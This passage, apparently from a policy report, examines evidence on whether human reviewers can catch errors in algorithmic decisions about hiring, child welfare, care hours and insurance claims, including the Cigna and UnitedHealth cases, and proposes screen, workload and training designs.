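Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic model's advice as readily as the fair model's. Without advice, they tended to favour women over men. The fair model's advice removed this preference but didn't reduce bias by nationality. The generic model's advice led them to favour men over women and biased them against Italian applicants.

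Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Those who received advice earned no more than those who did not, although the generic model's advice still passed its bias on to their choices.

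The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the generic models favoured men so strongly that they would probably have discriminated more against women if they had made the choices alone. Oversight seems to have weakened the effect of both the unfair and the fair advice.

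The payment scheme may also have mattered. The fair models were 84.5% accurate, compared with 91% to 92% for the generic ones, so the professionals had no financial reason to prefer them.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from the University of Washington. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally qualified. Their choices tended to copy the racial bias that the researchers had built into simulated AI advice.

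A reviewer could also follow advice only when it fits a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in three Dutch experiments, in which people made fictional decisions about teachers' jobs. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

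The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to algorithms, but they did not follow advice selectively either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. If they are right, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

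In these experiments, the participants trusted a machine no more than an expert. People can trust both too much, so this result doesn't show that civil servants resist wrong advice.

### Allegheny County's call screeners

A more encouraging result comes from Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline, where a technical fault caused the screening tool to show some wrong risk scores for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that the staff screening calls were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

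This is some of the best evidence that staff can correct a system's errors in a real service. The screeners had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could have noticed when a score didn't fit. But the fault affected how the software calculated the score, so the study doesn't show that screeners can recognise a correctly calculated score that turns out to be a bad prediction.

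Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared four years of screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the score alone had decided. Under the score alone, the rate of investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with a gap of 9 points in the screeners' decisions. In interviews, the screeners said they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limitations.

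A smaller gap isn't necessarily better, because staff could narrow it by overlooking Black children in danger. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) also object that the comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never intended the tool to decide alone. They instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool in August 2016, using nearly 80,000 reports, mostly about neglect.

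Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to order an investigation if a report involved a Black child. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterward. Screeners also seem to have missed fewer children in danger. The researchers counted a miss when screeners closed a report without investigating and a child from that family entered foster care within six months. Misses fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving white children, and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children.

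So the racial gap was smaller when screeners used the tool than it had been with screeners alone or would have been with the tool alone. The improvement over screeners alone was concentrated among reports with the highest scores, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or about 65%. For most of these reports, the software recommends an investigation by default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from limiting the screeners' discretion. Across all scores, the gap narrowed sharply in the first year and then widened again, but the reduction for the highest scores lasted.

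A before-and-after comparison can't fully rule out other causes, and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool. The meaning of the score also changed over the years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's human services department. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A screener who disregarded a high score in the early years may therefore have been right about the child even if someone reported the family again, as predicted.

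### The Colorado field experiment

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They investigate about 30% of cases and have a few minutes to discuss many of them.

The researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children to two groups, keeping children from the same household together. For one group, the team could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 after someone had read the report aloud. For the other, the software showed no score. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again, so the team never had an earlier score for a household in the control group.

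The score estimated a child's chance of entering foster care within two years, from less than 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. It was based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and didn't use the new report. The teams could have looked up almost everything that went into it. They didn't have to consult the score or follow it, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

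Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm to children independently of the social workers' judgements. They built an index from six kinds of visit that often accompany abuse or neglect, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score. By comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for those who didn't. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

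The statistical evidence for this is moderate. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference in the index at least this large about 5% of the time (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. All six fell, though no single reduction was significant at the usual 5% level. The trial found no clear change in how often people reported the families again or how often children entered foster care, but it was too small to detect even fairly large changes in foster care.

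Teams with the score investigated different families from teams without it, but not more families overall or more with high scores. Children in the families they left alone were less likely to be harmed later than children in families left alone by teams without the score. When teams with the score investigated, they found an injured child in about 11% of cases, compared with 6% for teams without it.

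Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped teams who didn't simply follow it because it saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new report added. The teams' notes fit this explanation. With the score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the team had written that something was unclear. But the trial can't rule out that a general reminder to consider the family's history would have worked as well as the score.

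The findings on race are much less certain. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate if the child was Black, while the rates were similar for teams with the tool. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The gaps in harm between richer and poorer children, and between ethnic groups, also appeared to shrink, but these changes weren't statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, but Grimon and Mills have since corrected it because of a problem with a software command.

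The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, partly because state law requires an investigation of some reports whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children with lower scores whom social workers had investigated would have been just as safe without the investigation. This assumption favoured the algorithm.

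Even then, the algorithm alone was estimated to do no better than social workers did with the score. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, its estimated result was slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance. The abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation is therefore too confident about children's health. The evidence on who gets investigated is stronger. Using the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than social workers investigated without it, with no sign that this would have protected them better.

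The trial shows that a score can help social workers make better decisions. Its main limitation for someone designing a review is that it didn't count how often they noticed a wrong score.

A newer trial partly confirms the Colorado results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors saw a risk score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or entered foster care, while little changed for the others. Fewer new reports of maltreatment followed, and the trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

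Unlike in Colorado, the extra attention here went to children with high scores. It is harder to tell whether those children were better off. Some of the fall in reports could be a side effect of the extra foster care placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that someone might have reported.

### Why the results differ

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly predate today's language models.

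The shortfall matters less to an office that can't legally let AI decide alone. Its alternative is usually staff working without the tool, and on average, people and AI together did better than people alone. But if a tool already outperforms the office's staff, their review may not make it more accurate.

Much of the variation probably depends on whether reviewers have information that the system lacks. The Colorado teams had just heard the new report, which the algorithm did not use. Grimon and Mills think this division also reminded the teams that their expertise mattered. By contrast, Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the models only the details that the professionals saw. The professionals could weigh those details differently, but they had no additional information. Before adopting a system, a deployer can list the information its reviewers will have that the system won't. If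 the list is empty, the review is unlikely to improve accuracy much.

Some errors are also easier to see than others. Allegheny's faulty scores could conflict with records the screener had already read, and the law students who reviewed debt cases could open the source page for each of the assistant's claims. But a radiologist can find a wrong suggestion only by assessing the mammogram again. Reviewers also benefit from learning how cases turned out, but they often don't find out. Allegheny's screeners heard nothing about what happened to families after their decision, and professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about the lack of feedback on their own performance and the AI's.

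Experience helps most when reviewers have practised the judgement they are checking. The very experienced radiologists had read thousands of mammograms, and were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to rate a mammogram correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The recruiters and bankers were also experienced, but not in using someone's age, income and interview score to predict how fast that person could add. A benefits office may have the same problem if it asks experienced caseworkers to review a kind of prediction they have never had to make.

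Higher stakes don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate, because people may have reasons to avoid one kind of mistake more than another. A judge will probably face public blame for releasing someone who then commits a murder, but rarely for detaining a harmless person. This could explain why American judges override risk scores in favour of detention. Loyalty to an employer can also bias reviewers' decisions. In interviews and workshops after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

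A better system can weaken reviewers' incentive to check it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and assessed applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. Improving a system's accuracy could therefore make its reviewers less useful, so a deployer should retest the reviewers after each upgrade.

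Finally, most experiments involve one person at a screen, whereas the Colorado teams had to discuss each family and reach a unanimous decision. *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight* argues that research on human oversight has not yet dealt properly with the hierarchical teams that make many public decisions. In Colorado, larger teams showed greater gains in equity on some measures, but the county hadn't assigned staff to teams at random, so team size may not be the cause. The teams also heard the whole report before anyone opened the score, so they could form their own view first.

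## Designing what the reviewer sees and in what order

The Colorado teams heard each report before anyone opened the score. With public-sector tools, however, the official usually sees the system's assessment first and then confirms or modifies it.

### Judging before seeing the output

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared judging a case before and after seeing an AI system's rating, with 150 participants in Spain. Each participant read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also rated each case, and its rating in the last one contradicted the statements. One group gave their own rating and then confirmed or modified the AI's, while the other group did this in the reverse order.

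In the last case, 66.2% of the people who judged first chose the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing the wrong rating. But most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the rating too. When they had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% chose the right answer, compared with 34.2% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's rating, while 67 chose "medium", which the statements didn't support. Many of them seem to have chosen "medium" as a compromise in response to the disagreement.

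A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result even though the evidence was clearer. The AI was wrong in three cases. With its rating visible, 31.3% of the people who had judged the cases first got all three right, compared with 29.5% of the others. When the AI was right, seeing its rating first improved people's own judgements in the first experiment but not in the second.

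So reviewers who judge before seeing the AI's output make a better first judgement, but they may then abandon it. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI for a second opinion and having another person or a committee settle disagreements. The wording of the final question may also matter. Participants in their experiments had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, even if they had just reached their own. Reviewers could instead be asked whether the output gives them a reason to change their own judgement, though the experiments didn't test this.

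### Interfaces that make people think

Having to judge first is one cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts quick thinking so that people analyse the problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Depending on the design, people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion, clicked a button to ask for it, or waited 30 seconds for it. The simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time. In those cases, people using these designs identified the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw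 the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People without any AI identified it 49% of the time.

The forcing designs did not improve accuracy overall. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), they also made people follow correct advice less often. They may still be worthwhile where following wrong advice does much more damage than ignoring correct advice, as when the advice is to cut someone's care.

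Forcing designs also slow reviewers down. Even a 30-second wait per case adds half an hour to a day of 60 cases. Participants found these designs more complex, and tended to catch the AI's mistakes best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

Later results are mixed. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), people finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar followed wrong suggestions less when they saw only part of the explanation. But in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), writing an answer before seeing the AI's did not prevent harm from statements the AI had made up. Participants found this step too much effort and relied on the AI more once it was no longer required. *AI Watchdog* (2026)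 cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce a biased AI's effect on decisions about mental health emergencies.

None of this justifies forcing reviewers to think hard about every case. Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strictest designs only where they are likely to improve the decision. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors* suggests using them when the AI isn't highly confident, but that would leave out cases where the AI is confident and wrong. For decisions about people's bodies, it is safer to choose cases by how severe the possible harm is.

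### What belongs on the screen

The wording of an output affects how people use it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts responded to fictitious calls about men in a mental health crisis by sending medical help or calling the police. Participants who received no advice showed no clear racial or religious bias. Others received advice from a model that the researchers had biased against Black and Muslim men, either as a recommendation to call the police or send medical help, or only as a flag for risk of violence. Among clinicians who received recommendations, the odds of calling the police across all their calls were about 1.5 times as high for a Black man as for a white man. Among clinicians who saw only flags, there was no clear difference.

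A flag leaves the reviewer to decide how to respond to the risk. But flags had little effect on the non-experts even when the model was unbiased, so flags may protect partly because people ignore them. Clinicians did follow the unbiased model's flags to some extent.

The reviewer also needs the material to make an independent judgement, starting with the source records, each with its date and author, rather than the system's summary of them. The affected person's account should appear beside the official records, in their own words, because it may be the only record of a recent change. An explanation of the system's output can't replace the records or the person's account, since it may make a wrong output more convincing.

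Missing and contradictory information should be conspicuous. For example, the EDPS recommends that a welfare system alert a human, and hand over the decision where necessary, when it finds undocumented hardship or income records that conflict with what someone declared. Blank fields should be flagged too, because a reviewer can easily read "no falls recorded" as "no falls".

The screen should also state the system's known weaknesses. Prison officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the people it rated high risk went on to reoffend. The rating may still be informative if other prisoners reoffend even less often. But the tool doesn't show officials the 18% figure, so they could easily take "high risk" to mean "will probably reoffend".

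### When a confidence figure helps

The EDPS recommends confidence scores to help people assess how reliable an output is. A score is useful if it varies between cases and is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the outputs marked 90% are right. A reviewer with an hour left can then spend it on the outputs marked 60%. About one in ten outputs marked 90% will still be wrong, and the score can't show which ones.

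A confidence score misleads when the reviewer takes it to cover more than it does. The Arkansas flowchart always gave the same result for the same answers, so it could have reported 100% confidence in Ethel Jacobs's hours even though the version in use left out her diabetes. A model can also assign high confidence to a prediction based on an out-of-date record. In the meal experiment, one design showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and people did no better with that design than with an explanation alone.

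The wording of an AI's error rate can affect how often people follow its mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify tissue samples for an invented disease with the help of a biased AI. People told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than people told that it was right 80% of the time, and they were less likely to repeat its bias when they later worked alone. A general warning about AI errors also helped, but in another experiment people who had the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it. The participants weren't doctors, so the size of the effect in a clinic is uncertain. Still, stating the error rate is easy, and it is most useful when it refers to cases like the one on the screen.

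### How much effort it takes to disagree

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The documents mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers the residence rights of EU citizens. The tool's data include information about people's health and vulnerabilities.

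Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have less time to change their decision after accepting a recommendation than after rejecting one, which may make a mistaken acceptance harder to correct. Privacy International complained to the ICO about the tool in August 2025 (*ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*).

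Privacy International gives no figures on how often officials reject recommendations, so the effect of this design is an inference, but a reasonable one. Suppose that accepting takes five seconds and explaining a rejection takes four minutes. An official who has doubts about 15 of the day's 60 cases can save almost an hour by accepting all 15, even without trusting the tool. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* treats reliance on AI as partly a matter of weighing effort against benefits, and this design increases the effort of disagreeing.

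Asking officials to explain why they reject a tool's recommendations can reveal faults in the tool and discourage arbitrary decisions. But accepting a wrong recommendation can also be arbitrary, and if officials don't have to explain acceptances, a manager can't tell whether they considered the case.

Accepting the system's recommendation should take as much effort as rejecting it. Neither button should be selected in advance, and both choices should require a short reason and stay open to correction for the same period. If one mistake is much worse than the other, the office can require more evidence for the more dangerous decision, such as a deportation or a cut in care, whether or not the system recommended it.

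Equal effort should mean more than two compulsory text boxes. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 150 people talked to a chatbot that steered them towards certain choices, such as a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. People followed it 71.7% of the time without a warning, 53.7% with a warning they could dismiss, and 63.0% when they also had to write a response to the warning. The last rate was not clearly better than the rate without a warning. Shopping with a chatbot is very different from casework, but the result is a reason to ask reviewers for something they can only supply by looking at the file, such as the document that supports their decision.

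### What to record

The system should save the reviewer's first judgement before revealing the output, and prevent anyone from editing that judgement later. It should then record which evidence the reviewer opened, the reasons for the decision, the final result, the output and the version of the tool. The software can log most of this automatically, though a log shows only that someone opened a document, not that they read it.

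Keeping the caseworker's judgements from before and after they see the output helps to find the cause of a mistake. Suppose someone's care falls to 28 hours and an appeal restores it to 40. If the caseworker first entered 40 and then changed it to 28, the output probably misled them. If they entered 28 before seeing the output, the cause is more likely to be in the file, the rules or the caseworker's own judgement. A record of only the final decision would look the same in both cases.

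### A proposed cut from 40 to 28 hours

Suppose a 61-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis receives 40 hours of home care a week. At her yearly review, a tool proposes 28, because it subtracts the help that relatives provide. In its data, her husband lives with her and spends 12 hours a week getting her up, washed and dressed every morning. He actually moved out in April. Her aide mentioned this in a visit note and the woman wrote it on her review form, but nobody updated the data.

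A poor screen shows "Recommended: 28 hours" in green, with a 94% confidence score and three reasons: stable condition, suitable equipment and support at home. The accept button is preselected, but rejecting the recommendation requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval. The aide's notes are in another system, and the review form is an attachment that the caseworker has no obvious reason to open. The caseworker accepts within a minute. The 94% is the share of past recommendations that caseworkers accepted, so every careless acceptance makes the tool look more reliable.

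A better screen takes the caseworker through these steps:

1. It shows the woman's own account, the aide's notes and the last assessment, with their dates but without the recommendation. A notice points out that they disagree about whether her husband lives with her.
2. The caseworker phones her to check, then enters the hours she needs for each task. They add up to 40, and the system saves them.
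3. The screen shows the tool's hours next to the caseworker's. They differ only on morning care. A note warns that the tool's information about relatives is often out of date.
4. The caseworker can choose 40, 28 or another number. Each choice requires a reason and a link to the evidence for it.
5. If the caseworker and the tool still disagree, a colleague decides. The colleague also checks a random sample of cases where they agreed, so that disagreeing doesn't single anyone out.

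Listing hours by task also discourages the caseworker from settling on 34 as a compromise. Nothing in the file supports that number unless the husband still comes on some mornings.

| Error | Poor screen | Better screen |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's data still list the husband, but other documents show that he left | Lets it through | Catches it before the recommendation appears |
| The caseworker forgets a task that the tool has counted | Doesn't arise, because the caseworker makes no estimate | Can catch it when the two sets of hours appear together |
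| Every document still lists the husband, because she has told nobody that he left | Lets it through | Lets it through unless she mentions it on the phone |
| The official rules allow too little time for each task | Lets it through | Lets it through if the caseworker uses the same rules |

The better screen might take 25 minutes per case, so an office might use it only for proposed cuts. The office would then miss anyone whose condition had worsened but whose hours the tool left unchanged.

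## Giving reviewers time, skill and power to disagree

Whether a caseworker phones the woman whose husband has moved out depends largely on how many other cases are waiting. Suppose an office gets 10,000 cases a month and a proper check takes 20 minutes. Checking every case takes about 3,333 hours a month. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for reviewing, after meetings, training and leave, the office needs 28 reviewers. If it hires five, they have 600 hours, or 3.6 minutes a case.

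Whoever approved five posts limited reviewers to 3.6 minutes per case, probably before any of them had opened a file, and nobody in this office has to decide whether that is enough. The five could instead check 1,800 cases properly and leave the other 8,200 unreviewed. That would be more honest, but in Britain and the EU those 8,200 would count as automated decisions.

An average review time also hides the cases that most need attention. If the average is 20 minutes and one case in ten takes two hours, the rest take only about nine minutes each. A flat limit of 20 minutes per case would give the easy cases more time than they need and the hard ones only a sixth of what they need. It makes more sense to set a monthly total of hours and let reviewers decide how to divide it among cases.

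### Cigna's bulk denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna had organised this review. Cigna's PxDx system checks each claim against a list of accepted diagnoses for each test or procedure. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off.

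According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or all the review time of more than 100 doctors. One former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It says PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that it never stops anyone getting care, because the review happens after treatment. It also told Becker's, a trade publication, that it "categorically" disagreed with the description of its process (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*). But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed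 PxDx claims. Muney defends PxDx, so he had little reason to make it sound worse than it was.

The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna plan members sued the company in California in 2023, alleging that it had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in 2025, though that doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

Cigna also set times for decisions that doctors did look into. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a decision on whether to pay for treatment before the patient gets it. The five reviewers in the invented office would have about as long. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues complaining to her that four minutes was too short for careful work.

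### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

The main complaint about UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, is that staff were under pressure to agree with a tool's prediction of how long a patient would need nursing care. More than half of those eligible for Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, now get it through private plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans may pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility after a fall or a stroke. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages these stays. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need by comparing them with six million others in a database.

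At naviHealth, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient and can approve more days but can't refuse them. If the coordinator doesn't approve them, a doctor called a medical director decides. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

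Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained documents showing that in 2022 coordinators had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected, and in 2023 within 1%. The company measured this target across all of a coordinator's patients. Under the 2023 target, if the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. A coordinator who let one patient stay four extra days because of an infection had to cut three days in total from the other nine patients' projected stays.

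Former employees said that supervisors wanted explanations when they missed the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including this target, and for late paperwork. She blamed the late paperwork on her caseload. Another coordinator had 27 patients, and up to 40 in one recent week. Coordinators who asked for more days said that the medical directors refused most of their requests. A supervisor conceded that one medical director "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

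UnitedHealth says that only medical directors refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set review dates. It told Ross and Herman that the 1% target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to an individual patient's care.

Much of both accounts could be true. A doctor might sign every refusal without looking at the prediction. The prediction would still influence the result if it helped set the review date and if coordinators risked their jobs by approving more days than predicted. UnitedHealth's defence concerns the doctors' power to refuse, so it doesn't address the alleged pressure on coordinators not to approve more days.

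The courts haven't settled whether the tool decided coverage. Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims but let them argue that the company had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In an *Order* of March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and on whether it had designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions.

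UnitedHealth denied the allegations again that September in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Elkins's *Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court has since extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others, according to a later *Scheduling Order* (2026).

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by its Democratic majority's staff, found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. In 2021 an internal company committee tentatively approved an automated model after hearing that it made reviews faster and increased refusals. The committee's minutes attributed the increase to the model finding evidence that the original reviewers had missed.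 UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, replied that the report "mischaracterizes" its clinical practices, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) reports that in June 2024 the contractor naviHealth refused 14% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, while insurers that handled requests themselves refused 11%. Insurers reversed almost all of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed, and the health department's inspector general questioned whether contractors get enough training and oversight. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, objected that the findings ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of such care (Becker's, *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*).

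These figures mostly concern admission to a facility, and UnitedHealth says its doctors have never relied on nH Predict to refuse admission. The figures suggest many first reviews were poor, but they don't show that reviewers were following the tool.

### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, used to require little prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Technology companies use AI and other software to screen requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Medicare promises that a licensed clinician will make every decision not to pay.

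The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, so a company that employs the clinicians can gain when they refuse a request. Medicare also adjusts the payments for quality, which should discourage careless refusals. But doctors signed Cigna's denials too, so a signature alone doesn't show that the review was meaningful. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many requests each clinician handles in an hour and how often they reject the software's recommendation.

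### Poland's unused override

Staff may have clear authority to disagree but hardly ever use it. For example, the Polish employment offices that the Dutch guidance mentions began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014, based on their answers to 24 questions. The profile determined what help someone could get, and those in the third profile got very little. According to official figures, staff changed the result in only 0.58% of cases.

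Employees had little time to reconsider anyone's profile and little guidance on what would justify changing it. Some managers discouraged changes, and the system recorded each one. An employee who thought a man belonged in a different profile therefore had to find the time, come up with a justification and put their name to it, while accepting the profile required none of this.

The 0.58% probably understates how often staff disagreed. Some steered the answers to get the profile they wanted, much as the Arkansas nurse would have had to do. This may have helped the person being profiled, but it made the software look more accurate than it was. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the profiling needed a proper basis in statute, and the government abolished it the following year.

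### What training should cover

More training alone would not have helped most of these reviewers. naviHealth says its new medical directors get eight to twelve weeks of training, including practice in applying Medicare's criteria under an expert. But Ross and Herman also describe a training document that told coordinators how to answer nurses who objected that a patient wasn't safe to leave. The coordinator was to reply that the tool's projections came from similar patients around the country, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company says the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Even so, an exercise like this gives staff practice in defending the prediction rather than testing it, which is what a reviewer needs to learn.

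Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say it isn't yet clear how to train reviewers of benefits systems, and advise agencies to monitor whether their approach works. A sensible course would start by having reviewers make the decision without the tool, then teach them what the tool leaves out and which kinds of case it tends to get wrong. Reviewers should also carry out an override from beginning to end, including the phone calls and the form, because people are less likely to attempt something they have never done.

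The most useful evidence supports having reviewers practice on cases where the tool is wrong. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software make mistakes during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely, than those who had only been told it could make them. The experiment was small and didn't involve decisions about people, but an office can easily copy the method. New reviewers would work through closed cases, some with wrong outputs, and then discuss the errors they missed. Most of the outputs should be right, or the reviewers will learn to distrust a tool that usually works.

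A course that explains the risks may not be enough. The doctors in Pakistan had just taken one, and ChatGPT's errors still lowered their scores.

### How skill declines

A reviewer who once made decisions well may lose that skill after years of approving the software's decisions. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that experienced operators who only watch an automated plant may lose their skill at running it.

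Some of the best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen but still did some examinations without it. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. All 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

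This was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload might explain part of the decline. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when nothing on the screen showed them where to look. Either lost skill or reduced attention would matter to an office that expects its staff to notice what a tool has missed.

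Reviewers can stay in practice by deciding some cases without the tool. If an unaided decision takes 30 minutes instead of 20, deciding one in ten of the 10,000 monthly cases this way would take about 167 extra hours a month, or between one and two more reviewers. New staff need more of this practice than experienced staff because they have never learned to make the judgement alone.

### The moral crumple zone

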